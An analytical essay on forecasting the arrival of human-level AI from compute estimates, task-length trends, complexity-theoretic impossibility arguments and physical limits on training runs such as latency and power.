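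His own research gave him a reason to believe this. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle by camera, and each picture took several minutes to process. It could take hours to find out whether a change had helped, and he couldn't test ideas that would make the program ten times slower. Faster computers would therefore speed up both the software and the search for better software. This is still a good argument, and much of modern AI research consists of trying things on large computers.

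He also argued that intelligence couldn't be impossibly hard to design, because large brains and complex behavior had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals. This is some evidence that evolution can produce intelligence more than once, but no animals other than humans have developed anything like human technology.

By 1998 Moravec had more evidence. Computers that did a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS they could follow ordinary roads. He wrote that AI programs had been stuck at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. Then the available power began doubling every year, and programs for reading text and recognizing speech improved quickly. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he concluded that the growth of computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive.

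The economist Robin Hanson challenged this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that Moravec's examples came from fields such as vision and chess, which many AI researchers had avoided because they lacked the computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, and faster machines might not help with those. Hanson also asked whether it would be better to dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

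Moravec answered with a simple model. He assumed that there are 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer, and that human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS. The price of computing halves every year, so the millionfold improvement takes 20 years. If seven-eighths of the researchers lose their jobs and the other 125 each get eight times the computing power, the hardware is ready in year 17. With ten researchers, each using a $10 million supercomputer, it is ready in year 14, but he didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

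The model therefore also needs an estimate of the amount of research required, which Moravec didn't have. Hanson pointed this out, and added that if extra workers were always equally useful, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware was cheap enough, then hire millions of people. This wouldn't work, because research takes time however many people do it. A forecast that goes straight from hardware to AI assumes that the research will be finished by the time the hardware is ready.

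Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2029 and expected the software to come from studying the brain with improving scanners. He also expected computing to keep getting cheaper at the same rate for decades afterwards. In about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why machines that could do research thousands of times faster than people wouldn't change the trend. Kurzweil answered that their research was what would keep the trend going. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if machine researchers sped up progress by exactly enough to leave the trend unchanged.

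Cotra handled the third premise differently, by including the search for software in X. Training is a search for software, so a project that can afford the training run doesn't need anyone to write the program. She also argued that once her route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken "that route or any cheaper route". She still assumes that the training method works at that scale, and that developers can work out the design and find enough data. This improves on Moravec's version, which treated finding the software as if it required no resources.

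### Three factors, one of them on a graph

Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge. The compute required falls as knowledge grows, while the compute available rises. AI arrives when the available compute reaches the required amount, but we can plot only the available compute over time.

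He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is true and the smartest person has an IQ of 190. If destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200, the danger begins in 15 years, and if it takes 250, in 90 years. Knowing the exact rate of decline doesn't help, because nobody knows the starting point.

How much compute researchers need can depend enormously on what they know. Yudkowsky imagines giving the researchers of 1960 an unlimited computer. Their quickest way to get AI might have been to simulate evolution, using 10⁴³ operations. Researchers who know how to train neural networks by small adjustments could need perhaps ten orders of magnitude fewer. Later discoveries should bring the number closer to what a single brain uses, but we don't know how fast, so Yudkowsky doesn't recommend extrapolating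 the trend.

He also thinks the same reasoning from biology would support absurd conclusions. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI should have arrived when engineers could supply 20 watts. We reject that inference because we know how differently brains and chips use energy, and he expects we would also reject the comparison of operations if we understood how each uses computation. This analogy somewhat overstates our ignorance, since programs already do parts of the brain's work, such as detecting edges and recognizing speech, and we can count their operations. But those counts measure the compute needed to run a system, and we can't infer from them how many operations it takes to discover a mind.

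Cotra's model does account for growing knowledge, by assuming that the compute needed for a fixed task falls steadily. Yudkowsky tested this assumption on the past. If the requirement halves every two or three years, a network built with the methods of 2017, before transformers, should need only about twice as much compute to match GPT-2. He found this absurd, and later measurements support him. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that an LSTM needs over 1,000 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²¹ FLOP, roughly GPT-2's scale. Cotra's rate was far too slow for that change of architecture. But the factor is finite, so in this case the gain from a new idea can still be expressed as extra compute.

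Shulman gave hardware the most attention because compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Kosoy objected that even a constant number of researchers produces new algorithms every year, so slow growth in their number doesn't mean they contribute little.

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review of Cotra's forecast gives growth rates of about 3.6-fold a year for physical compute and about 3-fold for algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 54% of the combined growth and algorithms 46%. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guessed that month, their share was 64%. Shulman's emphasis on compute was reasonable in 2021, when forecasters had little else to measure, but on these figures algorithms contribute too much to be treated as an afterthought.

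### When a compute bound gives a date bound

Karnofsky's main reply to Yudkowsky is that Cotra's estimates put an upper bound on the date. If a very wasteful method would work, and someone can afford it by some year, then transformative AI should arrive by about that year. A better method would only make it arrive sooner, so the forecaster doesn't have to know which method developers will use.

This reasoning is sound if four things are true:

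- The wasteful method would work with X, and people know how to carry it out.
- The supply of compute keeps growing until someone can afford X.
- Someone with enough money wants to spend it this way.
- Nothing else holds the project up for long, such as missing data or a legal ban.

An upper bound on compute covers only part of the first condition. The third condition is easy to overlook, but Moravec built his forecasts around it. In 1998 he thought the largest supercomputers would match the brain within ten years, but he didn't expect anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what an ordinary person could do. He turned out to be wrong, since AI companies now spend far more than that on a single model.

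Because each condition is uncertain, an upper bound on the date is a lower bound on the probability of transformative AI by that date. For example, Cotra gives her long-horizon amount of compute an 80% chance of being enough. Suppose there is also a 90% chance that this compute is available by the year when someone is forecast to first afford it, and an 80% chance that someone uses it successfully within a few years. If these are conditional probabilities, the chance of transformative AI by then is at least 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 58%. Other methods of reaching transformative AI can only raise this probability. Calling the year an upper bound without giving the probability makes the forecast sound much firmer than it is.

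Yudkowsky rejected the first condition. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a method "not too far off" from GPT was a strong contender. Karnofsky's view has held up better so far, since the leading models of 2026 are still transformers and can do original mathematics. Their developers added reinforcement learning and other methods, and nobody has trained one the size of a brain, so they aren't exactly what Yudkowsky was describing. But he predicted an early limit to roughly this approach, and it hasn't appeared.

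In the dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy objects that if Cotra's method might not work at all, her date isn't an upper bound, and Yudkowsky can't also say that it is predictably too late. Yudkowsky grants that this is partly fair. He says that biological estimates are very weak evidence about the date, and that he believes for other reasons that AI will arrive sooner than Cotra's median.

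To rule out early dates, a forecaster would need to know the minimum compute required. Cotra's figures are an upper bound on that minimum, so it is a mistake to read her date as the earliest possible one.

### Two retrospectives on Cotra's forecast

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extension of Cotra's model that included the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with newer measurements from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's date now looked too late.

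Both found that effective compute had grown much faster than the growth rates assumed in the models, but their numbers differ. We can compare them by calculating how long effective compute would take to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the gap between GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP and Cotra's median requirement of about 10³⁵. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, this takes 12 / log₁₀ g years.

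| Growth in effective compute | Source | Time for twelve orders of magnitude | Year reached from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | Assumed, according to Crox | 30 years | 2050 |
| 3.6× a year | Assumed, according to Astral Codex Ten | 22 years | 2042 |
| 10.7× a year | Observed, according to Astral Codex Ten | 12 years | 2032 |
| 12× a year | Observed, according to Crox | 11 years | 2031 |

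The 2.5× figure is closer to Cotra's own assumptions. Her rates for spending, prices and algorithms multiply to about 2.3× a year, and at that rate compute reaches her median requirement after 33 years, in 2053. At 3.6× a year, she would have forecast the early 2040s. Astral Codex Ten also gives 3.6× as the observed growth of physical compute alone, so giving it as her assumed rate may be a mistake.

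Two models provide a check on the observed growth of physical compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A little over six years later, GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times as much, which is also growth of 3.6× a year.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the late date mostly to the models' rate of algorithmic progress, which was about 1.3× a year when Epoch AI's estimate was 3×. Correcting only this would raise Crox's growth rate from 2.5× to 5.8× a year and shorten the crossing from 30 years to 16. The rest of the error came from physical compute. If algorithms made up 1.3× of the 2.5×, hardware grew 1.9× a year in the models, about half the observed rate.

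The review also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. The new growth rates alone moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then estimated that 2024 AI systems could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% would take six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Applying that assumption from the effective compute of 2024 models lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Together with the new growth rates, the lower requirement brought the central date to late 2028.

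The lower requirement depends on a percentage that is very hard to measure. A model can help with nearly every task in a research job and still not be able to do any of them alone, so the percentage depends on whether you count the tasks it helps with or only those it can do alone. Changing the requirement alone would have moved the date to 2032, slightly further than the growth rates moved it.

The years since 2020 have been a good test of Cotra's growth model. Physical compute grew at a fairly steady rate, larger training runs kept producing better models, and no new method made the old measurements useless. Kosoy had doubted that one smooth curve would connect very different algorithms, but this hasn't been tested so far because transformers have stayed in use. Astral Codex Ten notes that Yudkowsky was right in a different way. He had argued that AI would come before 2050 because either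 existing methods would succeed early or researchers would invent better ones, and the first seems to be happening.

None of this tests the requirement. Nobody had trained a model with 10³⁵ effective FLOP by 2026, so we don't know whether that is too much, too little, or no use at all. Many forecasters in early 2026 already expected human-level AI around 2030, but their agreement with the corrected date doesn't confirm the requirement, because very different requirements now give similar dates. Each extra order of magnitude delays the crossing by less than a year at 10.7× growth a year, compared with two and a half years at 2.5×. At the faster rate, the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest medians cover only about 13 years, from 2025 to 2037.

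This helps explain how very different methods can now give similar dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a median of about 2033 for Epoch AI's Direct Approach, as of March 2026. That method uses the loss of language models and no biology. Its agreement with biology-based methods provides only limited support for either, because two requirements that differ by a factor of 100 are less than two years apart at this growth rate. The same review warns that modest changes to the inputs can move such forecasts by decades, which is true mainly when growth is slow.

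Effective compute will grow more slowly if companies stop increasing their spending so quickly. If physical compute grew only as fast as its price fell, about 1.5× a year, and algorithms still improved 3× a year, effective compute would grow 4.5× a year, and each order of magnitude would take about a year and a half. If algorithmic progress slowed as well, perhaps because researchers had less compute for experiments, the compute requirement would affect the date as much as it did in Cotra's original forecast.

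### Forecasting from task length

Some newer forecasts avoid estimating a compute requirement by using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The forecaster picks the length at which AI would start to have some large effect, then extends the trend to estimate when models will reach it. One advantage is that the trend includes progress from every source, such as more training compute, better data or more reasoning time.

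Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI will start to seriously speed up its own development when it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. If the horizon is 8 working hours in February 2026, reaching 80 hours (two working weeks) takes 3.3 doublings, and reaching 500 hours (about three months of work) takes 6. AI would cross these thresholds in March 2027 and February 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in the spring of 2028 and early 2030 if it doubles every eight months.

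This is the three-premise inference with task length in place of compute. The premises are now that the effect needs a horizon of H, that models will reach H in year Y, and that a model that reaches H on tests will have the effect soon after. The second premise is much better supported than in the compute version, because METR measures working systems, but the other two are still guesses.

We can also convert H back into compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that, with unchanged algorithms, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. By that relationship, going from 8 hours to 80 takes about 170 times the compute, and going from 8 hours to 500 takes about 10,000 times. This range spans about two orders of magnitude, far less than the range of Cotra's anchors, mainly because the forecasters chose a narrow range for H.

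At 10.7× a year, the same relationship implies that the horizon doubles about every eight months. If it doubles faster than that, something other than cheaper and more efficient training must be helping. Astral Codex Ten describes the trend bending upward around 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated later progress, and the newer trend may not last.

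It is also unclear why a particular H should matter. Astral Codex Ten questions whether AI needs a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter parts. It suggests that many employees of AI laboratories may stay for less than a year, yet the laboratories still finish long projects. But if the horizon is measured at 50% success, the model fails too often for this kind of division to work. If one failure ruins a project with 20 day-long parts, a model that completes half of such parts will finish about one project in a million. To finish half the projects, it needs to succeed at about 97% of the parts. Checking and redoing failed parts would help a lot where mistakes are easy to spot.

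METR's tasks are also mainly software tasks with clear instructions and a way to score the result. Someone who spends three months on a research project has to decide which problem to work on, notice when the approach is failing, and persuade colleagues to change course. A model with a three-month horizon on the tests might manage only a week of such work. The AI Futures team's threshold refers to real work, and Astral Codex Ten warns that this threshold might correspond to a completely different number on METR's graph.

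## Can a compute estimate show that a system cannot be built?

"It can't be built" might mean that no machine could ever do the task, or only that nobody will be able to pay for one by some date. The ten-step forecast of a less than 1% chance by 2043 is only about what will happen by that date. Two other claims fall between these extremes, and each of the four needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it |
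|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | A proof that no program can do the task with any amount of compute |
| Impossible within physical limits | A minimum compute for the task that is more than physics lets anyone perform |
| Impossible with a given design | A proof about that design, or good evidence that it stops improving too early |
| Unaffordable by a given year | The cheapest workable requirement with that year's methods, and a forecast of the largest budget |

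A compute estimate can't show that a system is impossible in principle, because any finite figure implies that the task is possible. Roger Penrose, for example, uses Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof to argue that human thought isn't the kind of computation a conventional computer performs. If he is right, adding chips won't help. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, restates many such arguments in the language of computer science. A surprising number turn out to be claims that a system can't learn the task from a feasible amount of data, which leaves open whether some program could do it.

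To show that a system is physically impossible, an estimate must give the minimum compute the system needs, and nobody has such a minimum for general intelligence. The amount of compute that is physically available can also depend heavily on engineering. At the 10¹² FLOP per joule that Sharma assumes for 2026, the world's whole energy supply of 2 × 10¹³ watts could perform about 6 × 10³² FLOP a year, so Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 160 million years. On hardware at the Landauer limit, which no known machine comes close to, it would take less than six months if each operation erased a single bit.

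Limits are easier to prove for a single design. For example, an n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, so it can't add numbers too long to fit in that span. This proof doesn't require a compute estimate, and it doesn't apply to designs that work differently.

### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt to prove that engineers can't create human-level AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

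In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors that would be human-like in situation s. Dr. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair of situation and behavior comes up. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

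The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation in a human-like way. Blind guessing has a success rate of |B_s|/|B|, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. This margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n. Guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time passes. Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability.

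The theorem is that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive random strings labeled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The argument then goes as follows:

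1. Suppose some method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem quickly.
2. Give M the labeled strings, as if each string were a situation and its label were the human response.
3. Test the program that M finds on new strings, and repeat the whole procedure several times in case M was unlucky.
4. If the best program beats a coin toss, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

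The testing takes little compute, because 40,000 new strings reduce the random error to about a quarter of a percentage point, which is enough to tell 51% from 50%. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so M can't exist. This assumes that a large class of hard problems, called NP, has no fast solution even with random choices. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

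Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI created in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" that look human only until someone tests them rigorously.

### The distribution changes halfway through

The problem is in the second step. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that D is introduced as a distribution of human behavior, but the proof lets it be almost any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn human behavior very well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof rules out only a method that learns from every such distribution, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions can't be learned from examples.

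If the argument worked for human behavior, it would work for other tasks too. The mathematics would be the same if we replaced "human-like behavior" with "the right label for a photograph" in ImageNet, a standard collection of images that neural networks have learned to classify. The argument would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Real data are much more orderly than the theorem assumes. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images have a layered structure. Learning methods also have *inductive biases*, tendencies to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others. Convolutional networks learn well from images because their design suits that layered structure. So a problem can be intractable in general even though the cases people care about are easy.

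The proof might be repaired by appealing to people's ability to carry out algorithms. A person could calculate a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse, yet nobody could learn to predict hashes from examples alone. Guerzhoy replies that people do such calculations on paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out the steps or a secret key, the task may be impossible but isn't very interesting. A person who saw only the hashes couldn't learn to predict them either, so a machine's failure wouldn't show that it was less capable than people.

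The result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, although van Rooij and colleagues also describe it as one because Dr. Ingenia's data are perfect. Perfect data make the problem easier, but the proof also requires success on data unlike anything people produce, which may make it much harder.

The formal standard only requires doing slightly better than chance, which language models seem to do for text. A model with a loss of 1.9 typically gives the right next token a probability of about 15%, far better than chance when there are tens of thousands of tokens to choose from. Meeting the standard doesn't make the model human, and text is only part of human behavior.

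Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behavior efficiently, and nobody else has proved it either. The reply appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026. The same year, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeated the theorem's conclusion and added that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. Its main text doesn't address the objection about D.

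Even a repaired theorem wouldn't give a number of FLOP, because "intractable" only describes how fast the work grows. Some intractable growth is fairly mild. With n = 1,000, a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 10³⁰, which is within a few thousand times the largest training run of 2026. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is also intractable, but it needs about 10³⁰¹, which is hopeless. Ruling out the milder kind of growth would take a stronger assumption, such as the exponential time hypothesis, which is also unproven. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of that hypothesis among the recent results produced by AI systems.

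### Why adding chips stops helping

Limits on training runs are more useful for planning because they are numerical. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a three-month run could get with the chips and methods of the time. Above about 10²⁸ FLOP, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data. The fastest available connections between chips would raise this threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and the most any such run could reach is about 10³¹ FLOP.

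The waste starts inside the chip, which sits idle when it has to wait for data. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of one-byte numbers takes n³ multiply-and-add steps and moves at least 3n² bytes, so the chip does at most n/3 steps per byte moved. Nvidia's H100 can do about 299 steps in the time it takes to move one byte, so it needs tables of about 900 by 900 to stay busy. With 450-by-450 tables, it runs at half speed at best. Spreading a model over more chips gives each chip a smaller piece of the work and requires the chips to exchange more data.

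Developers can make the pieces larger by using bigger batches. A batch is the text that a model processes before each update to its parameters. More text gives a better estimate of how the parameters should change, but only up to a point. In a simple model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the progress from one update is proportional to

1 / (1 + b₀/b)

where b is the batch size and b₀ is a constant that depends on how well the model already predicts text. A batch of size b₀ gives half the greatest possible progress. A batch ten times larger gives 91%, so ten times the text achieves less than twice as much. They expect the useful batch size to grow only as the sixth root of training compute. The amount of text grows roughly as the square root, so a run with 1,000 times the compute needs about ten times as many updates, one after another.

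This leads to the *latency wall*. Each update can start only after the previous one finishes, and the same is true of each layer of the network within an update. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has 200 layers, that each update runs through them forwards and then backwards, and that the chips need 20 microseconds to exchange results at each of these 400 stages. One update then takes at least 0.008 seconds, so three months allows about a billion updates. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can be trained on at most 4 × 10¹⁵ tokens, however many chips the developer buys. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 2 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and the run takes about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

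Because the best model size grows along with the amount of text, the ceiling rises as the square of the number of tokens:

| Change to the example | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Half as many layers | 2 × 10³¹ |
| A year instead of three months | 7 × 10³¹ |
| Batches ten times larger | 5 × 10³² |
| Delays ten times longer | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Researchers do not yet know whether larger batches or shallower models would learn as well. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect faster connections to raise the limit by no more than a factor of 100, and think any further increase would have to come from new algorithms. Their assumptions are optimistic throughout, so real runs may reach the limit with less compute. But their calculation covers networks built mainly from large matrix multiplications and trained in the usual way. In reinforcement learning, thousands of copies of a model can write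 their attempts separately, and only the updates have to happen in order. A developer could therefore use far more FLOP on attempts than the limit allows for ordinary training.

### Power, chips and time

With 2026 hardware, a developer would run out of electricity long before latency became a limit. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, performing 10³¹ FLOP in three months takes 1.3 terawatts, about 27 times the 47 gigawatts that Sharma estimates all the world's data centers used on average in 2024. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the run would also need 1.3 billion chips, compared with about 100,000 used for GPT-6 Astra.

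We can reverse this calculation to estimate the most compute that a given power supply allows. Forecasters expect data centers to use roughly 110 gigawatts by 2030. If one developer got a tenth of that for three months, the run could reach about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the same efficiency. Chips that used a tenth of the energy per operation would raise this limit tenfold.

A longer run would need less power and fewer chips, but while methods and hardware are improving, starting later is usually better than training longer. If a given budget achieves four times as much each year as the year before, a project that waits a year and then trains for a year gets twice as much done as one that trains for both years with the old methods and chips. If progress stopped, developers would have less reason to keep runs short, so even the three-month limit depends on a forecast of progress.

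### Comparing a requirement with a ceiling

Cotra's medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 3,000 times the latency ceiling of 10³¹. That gap alone doesn't show that nobody can train such a model.

But the requirement assumes 2020 methods, while the ceiling counts actual operations. If efficiency has improved 3× a year since 2020, the requirement in 2026 is 3 × 10³⁴ / 3⁶ ≈ 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, about four times the ceiling, and at that rate it falls below the ceiling in 2027. If efficiency has improved 10× a year, the 2026 requirement is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is well below the ceiling.

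Uncertainty in the requirement and the ceiling makes the gap between them less conclusive. If their standard deviations are two orders of magnitude and one order of magnitude respectively, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 orders of magnitude. At the slower rate of progress, there is about a 39% chance that the 2026 requirement is below the ceiling. Without the adjustment for better methods, the calculated chance would be 6%.

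The power ceiling supports a narrower claim. At the slower rate, the requirement in 2030 is about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly six times what a tenth of the world's data centers could perform in three months. So if efficiency improves only 3× a year, the median is right and hardware gets no more efficient, nobody will train this design by 2030. To conclude that nobody will build transformative AI by then, we would also need to know that no design needing less compute would work, and Cotra's figure doesn't establish that.

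### What the brain proves

The brain runs on 20 watts and fits inside a skull, which is good evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible. To conclude that a computer could have it too, we have to assume that a computer can reproduce whatever matters about the brain's workings. Penrose denies this. Van Rooij and colleagues accept it, but they object to inferring that engineers can build such a computer just because one is possible. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

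They are right about that step, even though their theorem doesn't show that the task is infeasible. A brain is a finished system, and we can't derive from it a procedure for making another one in software. Sharma estimates that the world's data centers in 2024 had AI computing capacity equal to about a million brains, give or take a factor of ten, but nobody could turn that capacity into a million capable workers.

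Evolution produced the design at least once. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible number of steps, then either our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident or the usual assumptions about hard problems are false. Another possibility is that evolution solved an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. The argument shows only that the search can succeed with a planet and hundreds of millions of years. A company has neither, but it can direct its search much better than evolution could.

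Hardware thresholds are therefore poor guides to when a system will arrive. In 2020, ten V100 chips cost about $100,000 and were enough to reach Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The arithmetic for our 100-billion-parameter example model would have used only about 1% of their speed. But nobody in 2020 had worked out how to train a model of that size to be as capable as those of 2026.
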